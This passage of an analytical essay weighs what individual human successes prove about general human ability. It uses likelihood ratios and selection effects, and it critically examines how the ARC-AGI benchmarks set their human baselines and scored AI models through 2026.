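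In 2014 Ayako Sakakibara reported trying to teach absolute pitch to 24 Japanese children aged two to six. Two dropped out, and the other 22 all acquired it. The study had no control group, and families who keep up such training are hardly typical, so it does not establish that every child could succeed. It does suggest that far more people could acquire absolute pitch than its rarity implies. Adults have had far less success, so it may be that most people could have learned absolute pitch as young children but cannot learn it now.

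Great mental calculators seem still further from ordinary people. In 1980 Shakuntala Devi multiplied two thirteen-digit numbers in her head in 28 seconds. Part of the skill is remembering intermediate results, and practice can improve that kind of memory. That year Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who at first could repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, as most people can. After about 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79. He was a keen runner and remembered many groups of digits as running times.

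In a trial published in 2016, David Barner and colleagues randomly assigned about 200 Indian schoolchildren to either ordinary extra mathematics or lessons in mental abacus, a method of calculating with an imagined abacus. After three years the abacus group was better at arithmetic. But the lessons had not improved the children's general memory, and those who started with better spatial memory learned the method more successfully. Most people could probably become much faster at mental arithmetic, but the trial provides no reason to think that most could equal Devi.

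The evidence is weakest for research mathematics. Some of the underlying abilities are certainly widespread. *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) cites studies of two Amazonian societies with very limited counting systems, whose members estimate quantities in much the same way as people elsewhere. But a mathematician also needs years of study and a large body of earlier results. Even Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was largely self-taught, began from a printed collection of several thousand theorems.

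Nobody knows what share of people could become research mathematicians. No one has given a random sample of children an excellent mathematical education for twenty years and counted how many went on to prove something new. The American Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which followed people who had scored in the top 1 per cent on a mathematics test at about thirteen, provides some indirect evidence. Those in the highest quarter of this group later earned more doctorates, and published more in science and mathematics, than those in the lowest quarter. Differences in ability therefore appear to matter even among the very able, though early teaching may have contributed to the scores. There is still no basis for a critic to treat the ability as one that people in general could acquire, or for a defender to say that only a tiny minority could.

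### Grades of universality

In 2005 the psychologists Ara Norenzayan and Steven Heine proposed four grades for classifying mental processes by how universal they are:

- An accessibility universal exists in all cultures, serves the same purposes in each, and comes to people equally readily.
- A functional universal exists in all cultures and serves the same purposes, but people in some cultures use it more readily than people in others.
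- An existential universal exists in all cultures, though people may use it for different purposes.
- A non-universal is absent from some cultures. Reasoning with an abacus is one of their examples.

The rough sense of quantity found in the Amazon is a good candidate for the highest grade. Reading belongs with the abacus in the lowest grade, because many societies had no writing. This makes the scale hard to use for settling what humans can do. It classifies processes by their presence and use in existing cultures, and a process may be absent from a culture whose members could easily learn it.

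To place a process on the scale, psychologists have to study people in many cultures, which they have seldom done. Henrich and colleagues cite an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007, which found that 68 per cent of the people studied came from the United States and 96 per cent from Western industrialised countries. Those countries have only 12 per cent of the world's population. Many of the people studied were undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues called such populations WEIRD, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and argued that they are often unusual compared with the rest of humanity.

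Henrich and colleagues give the Ultimatum Game as an example. A player receives some money and offers part of it to a stranger. If the stranger rejects the offer, both get nothing. In industrialised societies people typically offer 40 to 50 per cent, and strangers often reject offers below about 30 per cent. Some researchers had taken such results as a sign that humans evolved to make fair offers and punish unfair ones. But in small societies where people deal with one another only face to face, players made low offers and the recipients accepted them. Henrich and colleagues remarked that if the theorists had been Tsimane, a people of the Bolivian Amazon, and had seen only Tsimane results, they would have built a different theory of human nature, and it would have fitted those results perfectly well.

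Their most famous example has held up less well. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines appear to differ in length because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A 1960s study of 16 societies found that American undergraduates judged the lines equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other, while San foragers of the Kalahari showed no measurable illusion. A popular explanation was that people learn to see the illusion by growing up among buildings with straight edges and corners.

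Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, disputed this explanation. The illusion also works with curved lines, and even with dots in place of lines, as Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* reports. Amir and Firestone also pointed to children born blind who experienced the illusion soon after surgery gave them sight. If they are right, the illusion is probably part of the shared design, and the San results need another explanation. The wider question about vision remains open, since researchers recently found that people in rural Namibia differ markedly from British and American city-dwellers on other illusions.

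A large replication project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), also found less variation than the work of Henrich and colleagues might suggest. It repeated 28 psychological studies with about 15,000 participants in 36 countries and territories, and found little difference in effect size between more and less WEIRD cultures. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether the project could have detected such differences. Henrich and both his co-authors on the original WEIRD paper helped write this critique, so they were defending their own work, but the concern is reasonable. Most participants came from university subject pools or an online work platform, and students in different countries may resemble one another more than they resemble their less educated compatriots.

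None of this refutes the argument from shared design. Henrich and colleagues expected people everywhere to share much of their psychology, and they took no position on what caused the differences they described. But their evidence does undermine the practice of observing one group and drawing conclusions about all humans. They thought it reasonable to generalise from a narrow sample when there is evidence that populations vary little in the relevant respect, or when the sample is near the middle of the human range. Leading mathematicians and composers are far from the middle in the abilities that made them famous.

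### When one person is evidence about everyone

A single person can be excellent evidence about everyone else when the question is how people are built. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing tissue from the inner part of both temporal lobes of his brain. Afterwards Molaison could form almost no new memories of facts or events. Neuroscientists inferred that other people also need this tissue to form such memories, and studies of patients with similar damage later confirmed it. The inference was sound because everyone has these structures and there was no reason to think Molaison's had worked unusually before the operation.

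One person's success at a difficult task is evidence of what other people can do only under certain conditions. The evidence is stronger if the person started with ordinary ability. The student who learned to repeat 79 digits is better evidence about most people's potential than Devi is, because his memory was average before he practised. It also matters whether other people could have the same training, at the same age if age makes a difference, and whether those who get it succeed. A second student trained in the same way eventually repeated more than 100 digits, which makes it less likely that the first had some hidden gift. Whole countries have in effect run the same test for reading by teaching it to their populations.

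Even if Einstein discovered relativity with mental machinery that all humans share, a computer program's failure to discover anything comparable is poor evidence that it lacks that machinery, because almost all the humans who have it discover nothing comparable either. A critic can appeal to shared machinery without claiming anything about what other people might achieve, but to show that a program lacks it, he needs a task that nearly everyone who has it can do, such as following a simple story.

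## How much a few successes prove

How much one person's success proves about other people also depends on how that person came to our attention.

### One person at random, and one in 10,000

Suppose there are two hypotheses about a task X. Under G, for "general", 90 per cent of people would succeed if they tried it. Under R, for "rare", only one person in 1,000 would. A researcher picks one person at random from the whole population and asks her to do X, and she succeeds. Her success was 900 times as probable under G (0.9) as under R (0.001). This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly her success favours G over R.

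Suppose a newspaper reports only that at least one of 10,000 people who tried X succeeded. Under G, this is practically certain. Under R, each person fails with probability 0.999, so the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. At least one success is therefore nearly certain under R too, and the report favours G by only about 1.00005 to 1. The table shows how the evidence weakens as the group grows.

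| People who tried X | Chance of at least one success under R | Likelihood ratio in favour of G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 900 |
| 10 | 1% | 100 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 1.00005 |

Mozart's symphonies are the same kind of evidence as the newspaper report. People choose him as their example, out of everyone who has had the chance to compose, because he succeeded.

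Adding more names helps little. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with a long list of cardiologists who committed fraud, harassment and worse, then admits that the profession was chosen more or less at random. The essay points out that a country of a billion people would supply a million true examples of robbers even if only one person in 1,000 were a robber. A list of successes tells us how common an ability is only if we also know how many people tried. Among 10,000 people we would expect about 9,000 successes under G and about ten under R, so even a rough count would show which is right.

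### From evidence to belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* describes likelihoodism, a family of views on which such likelihood ratios objectively measure how strongly evidence supports one hypothesis over another. What we should believe also depends on how plausible each hypothesis was beforehand, so we multiply the earlier odds by the likelihood ratio. Someone who thought R a hundred times as probable as G should, after the random person's success, think G nine times as probable as R. If she had instead seen the newspaper report, she should still favour R by about a hundred to one.

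The statistician Richard Royall illustrated the distinction with an example, which Error Statistics' *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) discusses while criticising his approach. Someone shuffles an ordinary-looking pack of cards and turns over the ace of diamonds. This was certain if all 52 cards are aces of diamonds, and had a probability of 1 in 52 if the pack is normal, so it favours the trick pack by 52 to 1. Any other card would have favoured a different trick pack just as strongly. Some people find this disturbing, but Royall replied that they are confusing evidence with belief. The card is evidence for the trick pack, but too weak to overcome our good reasons for thinking that most packs are normal.

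A random person's success at X is most probable if everybody can do X, but that is no reason to believe that everybody can. The success is strong evidence against R, but it only weakly favours G over the hypothesis that half of all people would succeed, by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

### Two testers out of ten

Benchmark designers sometimes count a task as solvable by humans if a small fixed number of testers solved it. For example, the ARC Prize Foundation considered a puzzle game for its benchmark (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) only if at least two of ten testers completed it.

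We can work out how often a task will meet this criterion. Let p be the share of people who can solve it, and suppose that the ten testers are a random sample and work separately. Each tester fails with probability 1 − p, so all ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10. The chance that one particular tester succeeds while the other nine fail is p(1 − p)^9. Any of the ten might be the one who succeeds, so the chance of exactly one success is 10p(1 − p)^9. In every other case at least two testers succeed, and the probability of that is

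1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9.

| Share of people who can solve the task (p) | Chance that at least two of ten testers solve it |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 62% |
| 0.4 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 99.8% |

The criterion is good at excluding tasks that almost nobody can solve. A task that only one person in 1,000 could solve would pass about once in 22,000 trials. But the criterion barely distinguishes a task that 40 per cent of people can solve from one that 60 per cent can. A task that only one person in five can solve will pass more often than not.

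A designer who wants tasks that most people can solve should require more successes. If eight out of ten testers had to solve a task for it to pass, a task that 90 per cent of people can solve would pass 93 per cent of the time, and one that half of people can solve would pass only about 5 per cent of the time.

### Keeping only the tasks that pass

Designers usually try out more tasks than they need and discard those that fail. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), for instance, report in *ARC-AGI-2* that they deliberately produced extra tasks because they expected to lose some. This practice is acceptable, but it changes what the results mean.

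Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate tasks, each of which only 10 per cent of people can solve. About 264 of them will pass the two-of-ten rule. The designer can truthfully say that humans solved every task in the final set, although nine people in ten would fail at any given one. The results will also make the tasks look easier than they are, because the designer has kept those whose testers happened to do well. An average of 2.3 testers out of ten will have solved each task that passed, which suggests a success rate of 23 per cent instead of the true 10. If ten new people tried each of the 264 tasks, only about a quarter of the tasks would pass again.

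Real candidates vary in difficulty, so the filter removes many of the hardest. How much this improves the final set depends on the mix of difficulties the designer started with. If 900 candidates can each be solved by 10 per cent of people and another 100 by 60 per cent, about 238 of the hard ones and nearly all the easier ones will pass. About 70 per cent of the final set will then be tasks that only 10 per cent of people can solve.

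Retesting rejected tasks weakens the filter further. If the designer gives a rejected task to ten new testers without making it any easier, a task that 10 per cent of people can solve has a 46 per cent chance of passing within two rounds and a 60 per cent chance within three. If the designer instead changes the task so that more people can solve it, p itself rises. In either case, the safest estimate of how many people can solve the chosen tasks comes from testers whose results were not used to choose them.

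### The best of a large group

When a test gives scores rather than passes and failures, judging a group by its best score can be misleading, because that score depends heavily on the group's size. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), about two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean. On average, the best of 10 people drawn at random will score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2.

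These figures come from the chance that everyone in a sample scores below some score x. If F is the share of the population below x, that chance is F^n for a sample of n people. When F^n is one half, the best score is as likely to be above x as below it. The average best score is slightly higher than this midpoint, because a few samples contain someone exceptional. *Accurate Approximation to the Extreme Order Statistics of Gaussian Samples* (Chen and Tyler, 1999) shows that setting F^n to 0.5264 instead gives a very good approximation to the average. For 100 people, F is then about 0.9936, so the best of them typically has a score that only about one person in 156 reaches.

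The best score keeps rising as the group grows, but more and more slowly. For ten billion draws, somewhat more than the number of people alive, *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. Real abilities may not follow a bell curve that far from the mean, so the figure may not be accurate for people.

We cannot work out the mean from any of these figures. If the best of 1,000 people scores 82 on a test, the mean might be 34 with a standard deviation of 15, 50 with a standard deviation of 10, or 66 with a standard deviation of 5. Someone who knows only the top score cannot tell which is right, but most people would be poor at the task if the mean were 34 and fairly good at it if the mean were 66.

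Two groups with the same mean and spread may also have very different top performers if one group is much larger. *Why are (the best) women so good at chess?* (Bilalić, Smallbone and colleagues, 2009) compared the 100 best male and 100 best female chess players in Germany. The men were stronger, but far more men than women play chess. Bilalić and colleagues calculated that the difference in numbers alone would produce 96 per cent of the gap.

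Other researchers have disputed that figure. The chess grandmaster and economist David Smerdon reviews the replies in *Men, Women and Nigel Short 2*. He did not find Knapp's rebuttal very convincing about average players, but was more interested in a study by Howard, which found that group size could not fully explain the gap at the very top. The dispute is about how much of this gap comes from group size, and it does not affect the mathematical point that a larger group will tend to have better champions even if its typical member is no better.

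### Possible and common

One success proves that a human can do a task, provided that luck, cheating and prior knowledge of the answer are ruled out. It does not prove that the ability is common. When a machine fails at a puzzle, such a success shows that the puzzle could be solved. The same standard applies to a machine's success, although the number of attempts matters if luck could have produced it.

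Luck is harder to rule out in a large group. If 10,000 people each try one combination on a three-digit lock, about ten will open it, and none of the ten has any special ability with locks. To guard against such flukes, ARC-AGI-3 requires that a program playing at random win a level no more than once in 10,000 tries.

Psychologists face a similar problem when they test whether an effect exists in individual people. In *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021) distinguish two hypotheses. The global null is that nobody in the population shows the effect, and the majority null is that fewer than half do. Rejecting the global null establishes only that some people show the effect.

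Suppose a test gives people without an ability a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If nobody has the ability, the chance that at least two out of five people pass is about 2.3 per cent. (Ince and colleagues give 0.12 per cent for this case, but that is the chance that three or more pass.) Two passes are therefore fairly good evidence that somebody has the ability, but they are very weak evidence of how many people have it. Even if neither pass was due to luck, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of people who would succeed runs from about 5 to 85 per cent. With 200 such passes in 500 attempts, the interval narrows to about 36 to 44 per cent.

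Ince and colleagues directly estimate the share of a population who would genuinely pass a test, correcting for luck. If that share is g, and everyone else has a 5 per cent chance of passing anyway, the expected pass rate is g + 0.05(1 − g). In one of their simulations, 32 of 50 people passed (64 per cent). Solving for g gives about 62 per cent, and they give a plausible range of 47 to 76 per cent. This estimate leaves out anyone who has the ability but fails to show it on that particular test.

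The parity reply is also a claim about how common an ability is, and a few failures support it only weakly. A defender may ask ten people to do X, see them all fail, and conclude that most people can't do it. But if a tenth of people could do X, ten people chosen at random would all fail 35 per cent of the time, and if a quarter could, about 6 per cent of the time. Ten failures are good evidence that most people can't do X, but they don't show that the ability is very rare.

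### Testers who are not independent or not typical

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, meaning that once we know the overall share, one person's result does not affect or predict another's. Two successes by random people who worked separately would favour G over R by 900 × 900, or 810,000 to 1. If the second person copied the first, the ratio would still be 900 to 1.

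Copying also makes the two-of-ten rule much easier to satisfy. If testers share their answers, one solver is enough for all ten to succeed, and a task that 10 per cent of people can solve will meet the rule 65 per cent of the time instead of 26 per cent.

Testers' results can be correlated even if the testers never speak to one another. Suppose success depends entirely on whether a person's school taught a certain trick, and the designer recruits all ten testers from one randomly chosen school. Then either all of them succeed or all of them fail. If one school in ten teaches the trick, the task will pass 10 per cent of the time, and ten successes are no more informative about the population than one.

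The other assumption is that the testers are a random sample of the population we want to describe. People who volunteer to solve puzzles may well be better at them than most. If 10 per cent of the public but 40 per cent of volunteers could solve a task, it would pass the two-of-ten rule 95 per cent of the time with volunteers as testers. Choosing skilled subjects also shrinks the likelihood ratio. Suppose the researcher in the first example had chosen her subject from a club of enthusiasts, of whom 95 per cent would succeed if G were true and 20 per cent if R were true. The same success would then favour G by less than 5 to 1.

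A random sample can become biased when people drop out, because those who leave may be the ones who would have failed. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving visual puzzles, 242 of the 946 participants in one experiment left incomplete data. If 100 people start a test, 40 succeed, 35 fail and 25 leave, the success rate among those who finished is 53 per cent. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 40 per cent, if everyone who left would have failed, to 65 per cent, if they would all have succeeded.

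## The ARC-AGI puzzles and the claim that humans solve them all

The best-documented use of the argument from human success involves ARC-AGI, a series of three puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019 and the ARC Prize Foundation now runs. The foundation reports that humans can solve all or nearly all of the puzzles, and it has cited machines' lower scores as evidence that nobody has built AGI. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which ARC Prize posted in April 2026, states the argument most briefly, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt."

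### The puzzles

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for instance by filling in every enclosed shape. The test taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. Every task has a different rule. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve more steps. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take an average of about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task.

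ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small video games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Each environment has several levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the grid puzzles as hard for machines yet easy for people. To achieve this, the designers rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, which children typically acquire before age four. A machine may fail a law exam because it lacks the facts, or pass it because it has memorised them. If untrained people solve a puzzle at first sight and a machine cannot, missing facts are less likely to explain the machine's failure. Easy puzzles also make step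 (4) of the argument, that general intelligence requires X, easier to believe. The designers therefore need evidence that ordinary people find the puzzles easy.

### Three human scores

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists a human score of 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, which comes from the better of two people who tried the private tasks. The other scored 97 per cent, and together they solved every task, as Chollet and colleagues report. Scores were lower in the H-ARC study, where 1,729 online workers tried the public tasks. On average, they solved 76 per cent of the training tasks and 64 per cent of the harder evaluation tasks. But about ten workers tried each evaluation task, and at least one of them solved it in 99 per cent of cases.

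The human score of 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 means that each task had at least two solvers; it is not any one person's score. ARC Prize tested candidate tasks on over 400 people in San Diego, with about nine or ten people per task, and dropped the more than 300 tasks that fewer than two people solved.

ARC Prize scores commercial models on a semi-private set of 120 tasks. One analyst estimated from a chart in the benchmark's technical report that an average of about 4.8 testers solved each task. That is 53 per cent if nine people tried each task and 48 per cent if ten did. ARC Prize has published higher averages of 60 and 75 per cent, but the 75 per cent probably reflects the many easier tasks in the public training set. The payment method may have lowered all these figures. Testers earned $5 for each task they solved and had 90 minutes in total, so they could earn more by skipping hard tasks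 and looking for easier ones.

The table compares the three published scores with what the average tester achieved. The last figure for ARC-AGI-3 comes from data discussed below.

| Benchmark | Published human score | What the score means | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 98% | The better of two people | 64% on public evaluation tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 100% | Every task had at least two solvers | About 48% to 53% on semi-private tasks |
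| ARC-AGI-3 | 100% | Every environment had at least two solvers | 42% on public environments |

ARC-AGI-2 is meant to be harder than ARC-AGI-1, and people take ten times as long over it, but the published scores alone make it look slightly easier for people. The choice of human figure also affects how well machines appear to be doing. In late 2025 a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, which was little more than half the published human score but about the same as the average tester's.

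### How ARC Prize tested people on ARC-AGI-3

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation recruited members of the public and tested them in person in San Francisco. It reported 458 participants in its April post and 486 in its paper. It did not select them for skill at puzzles and did not mention ARC Prize or AI testing to them. They varied in age, income, education and occupation, but they were not a random sample, since they all had to be in San Francisco and free for 90 minutes on a weekday.

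Participants received between $115 and $140 for a session, plus $5 for each environment they solved, and worked through about nine environments. They had one attempt at each environment but could restart the level they were on. They were prompted to stop after 20 minutes and had to stop after 30.

A player had to complete every level to solve an environment. If fewer than two players did so, ARC Prize left the environment out or sent it back to its developer for changes. It tested 414 candidates and kept 135. It may have rejected some of the other 279 for different reasons, such as being too similar to another game. But because it removed or revised environments that proved too hard, the 100 per cent figure reflects how it selected environments and is not a finding about people.

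ARC Prize also left out some unsuccessful players. It counted an attempt only if it lasted more than 30 actions, so people who gave up almost at once were not counted as failures. It also discarded the sessions of a few participants who rushed through the environments with little effort, apparently because they had misunderstood the bonus. Both exclusions probably raised the success rate. But the median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes, so some players who gave up might have succeeded if they had used the remaining time.

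### How often people succeeded

ARC Prize published the results for the 25 environments in its public set. People made 342 attempts and solved the whole environment in 145 of them, or 42 per cent. One environment had 54 attempts, far more than any other, but giving each environment equal weight raises the average only to 45 per cent.

Success rates ranged from 2 of 14 players to 10 of 10. In six environments more than half of the players succeeded, in four exactly half did, and in the remaining fifteen fewer than half did. In its paper, ARC Prize concludes that humans can "reliably solve the environments" within limits on time and actions. That conclusion is too strong, because a typical player failed in most of the environments in the table. The success rate is probably lower in the private environments, which ARC Prize describes as significantly more difficult for both people and machines.

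Many of the failures were near misses. In the environment bp35, only 2 of 14 players completed all nine levels, but four others completed eight. In sp80, 2 of 12 players completed all six levels, while seven completed two or fewer. The two environments have similar success rates, but most players evidently worked out much of bp35 and very little of sp80.

Too few people played each environment to estimate precisely what share of the population could solve it, either. Even if the 14 players of bp35 were a random sample, their 2 successes would be compatible with anything from about 2 to 43 per cent of people being able to solve it. The paper also describes ten testers per environment, but most environments in the table had more. If only a tenth of people can solve a task, having 14 testers instead of ten raises the chance of finding at least two solvers from 26 to 42 per cent.

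People outside ARC Prize's panel have also solved the public games. For an independent study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) paid online players to describe their thoughts aloud as they played, with up to an hour for each game, twice ARC Prize's limit. The researchers collected 144 complete solutions from 64 people, covering all 25 public games. Their data cannot show how common the ability is, because players first had to beat a practice game within ten minutes and the analysis included only the games that people finished.

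These recordings also show that players can solve a game at first sight without understanding it immediately. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 failed attempts by successful players to reach some goal within a game. The players recovered from 916 of them.

### The scoring formula

A machine's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes as well as on how many levels it completes. If h is the human baseline for a level and a is the number of actions the machine took, its score for that level is

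(h / a)².

A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the score for each level at 115 per cent. The formula printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132 per cent, but the accompanying text supports the lower figure. ARC Prize then takes a weighted average of the level scores in each environment, counting the first level once, the second twice, and so on. A machine that completes only the first four of an environment's five levels can score no more than 10/15, or 67 per cent, however few actions it takes. The final score is the average over all environments.

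At first, h was the number of actions taken by the second-best player on the level. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player and raised the cap for each level from 100 to 115 per cent. It changed the baseline because on at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest count impossible to reach, so a very demanding baseline partly measured luck. It raised the cap because a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one could still finish below 100 per cent. ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point.

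The choice of baseline can matter much more on a single level. Suppose ten people try a level and six finish it, taking 20, 24, 30, 40, 50 and 80 actions. A machine finishes in 48. Under the old rule, h is 24, so the machine scores (24/48)², or 25 per cent. Under the new rule, ARC Prize takes the higher of the two middle values when the number of finishers is even. h is therefore 40, and the machine scores (40/48)², or 69 per cent.

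The four people who did not finish have no effect on either score. If they counted as slower than everyone who finished, the median of all ten people, calculated the same way, would be 80 actions, and the machine's score would reach the cap of 115 per cent. If only four of the ten had finished, the median person would not have completed the level.

The "median human" in ARC-AGI-3 is therefore the median of those who succeeded. This matters most on the last levels, which the fewest people complete and which count most toward the score. The ninth level of bp35 makes up a fifth of that environment's score, but only two people finished it. The median player is the slower of the two, who was also the second-best player under the old rule.

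We can use the same formula to estimate what people would score. For the five public environments with exactly ten attempts, ARC Prize lists how many levels each player completed. If every player had been fast enough to earn the highest possible score for those levels, someone who completed six levels out of seven would score 75 per cent, and someone who completed none would score zero. The average over all players and environments would be about 67 per cent. Their real average must be lower, because many players were slower than the baseline. This average is a better comparison for a machine's score than the 100 per cent that ARC Prize reports for humans, which measures something else.

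### Machine scores in 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, the highest score among the leading models that ARC Prize tested. The parity reply would have been a poor answer to these results. Most people could not solve a typical environment either, but the average tester still did far better than every model. The argument from human success did not depend on the claim that humans solve everything, because a human success rate of 42 per cent would have supported it just as well.

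The low scores depended partly on the harness, the software that passes each new grid to the model and determines how much of the earlier game the model can use. In a variant of the environment tr87, Opus 4.6 scored zero by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness from Duke University. In another environment, bp35, it scored zero with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids and use the controls, but that specially built harnesses did not carry over to unfamiliar environments. It decided to exclude such harnesses from its official leaderboard.

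By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 7.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Later that month, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent for the Anthropic model of that name. OpenAI thought that the official harness had lowered GPT-5.6's score. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 completed all six levels of an environment called cd82. No leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level of cd82, though 8 of 11 human testers had solved it.

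The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet responded by ruling out harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize later began publishing results from two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, as OpenAI had proposed.

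ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, reports that Astra, the next OpenAI model, scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. In one run with the adapter, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. That baseline is the median among players who finished, so including those who failed could only have made the result look more favourable to Astra.

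ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness because it allows companies to be compared directly, and because the foundation believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the environments under those conditions. The adapter seems better for a comparison with people, because human testers could remember what they had been thinking a few moves earlier and nobody made them rely on notes. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* mentions the complaint that rival developers had no access to the adapter behind Astra's score. This would matter for ranking companies, but it does not make the comparison with people unfair.

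Other companies' models have since come close to Astra's best score. The table gives the highest score that ARC Prize lists for each of four models, rounded to one decimal place. The Standard scores for the last three come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the technology news site Paktechstan.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Highest score listed |
|---|---|---|---|
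| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize does not state the harness beside the highest scores, but Faisal says that the OpenAI and Google models in the last three rows achieved theirs with a provider adapter. At those scores, machines beat the average tester on every measure discussed here. With the Standard harness, the comparison still depends on which human figure is used. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent is well below 100 but close to 67 per cent, the highest average our group of testers could have had, and the testers were playing easier environments.

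Training may account for some of the machines' success. ARC Prize believes that leading models had trained on puzzles like those in its first two benchmarks. It cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the correct colours for the numbers in an ARC-AGI-2 grid, although the prompt had not said which number stood for which colour. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize made the private environments unlike the public ones so that such training would help less. Companies may still have trained their models on many similar games, whereas the human testers had no special training.

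### ARC Prize's defence, and its verdict on Astra

When ARC Prize changed its baseline in April, it repeated its core claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3. It defended the claim by noting that at least two people, and "typically five or more", had beaten each environment, out of an uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the public. The published table supports the "typically five or more" description, since 16 of the 25 environments had at least five solvers.

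The defence is a good answer to the suspicion that the puzzles require a rare gift, since the two-solver rule would exclude almost all such puzzles. But the claim that humans solve them all combines the successes of different people on different environments. Testers tried about nine environments in a session, so the results do not show that any one person could solve all 135. A reader who learns that humans score 100 per cent and a machine scores 30 may easily assume that one person could.

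At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to around the time of this model, Live Science reports. ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but did not claim that the model was AGI. It said it had made clear from the start that a perfect score would not prove that a machine was AGI. It explained that the test's environments have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

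This is consistent with the foundation's statement in April if solving such puzzles is necessary but not sufficient for general intelligence, since a machine could then solve them and still lack it. But the human data can no longer support the argument ARC Prize used them for in April, because step (3), that no machine does X, is now false when X is solving these environments. A critic who still thinks that machines lack general intelligence has to choose a different X.

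According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 with tasks that require people and machines to create new ideas. If only a few people can do that on demand, the foundation may find it much harder to assemble a panel of ten in which two succeed.

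## Choosing which humans set the standard

On ARC-AGI-3, a machine that scored 62.7 per cent was either far below humans or close to them, depending on which human figure it was compared with. People who accept the same data can still disagree about whether a machine has reached human level, because they are comparing it with different humans.

### The reference class problem

Philosophers first met this difficulty in the theory of probability, where they call it the reference class problem. One case belongs to many classes, and each class gives a different answer. For example, an insurer may want to know how likely a fifty-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons is to live to eighty. Fifty-year-old women, smokers and marathon runners survive at different rates, and she belongs to all three groups.

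Many philosophers thought this was a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency within a class. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that most rival theories face versions of it. He proposed treating every probability as conditional. The woman has one probability of reaching eighty given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, and we need not ask what her probability is without such a condition. He accepted that a practical problem remains, since the insurer must still choose which probability to act on.

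"Human level" also depends on which humans set the standard. Unless a machine beats everyone or loses to everyone, it is above the level of some groups and below the level of others.

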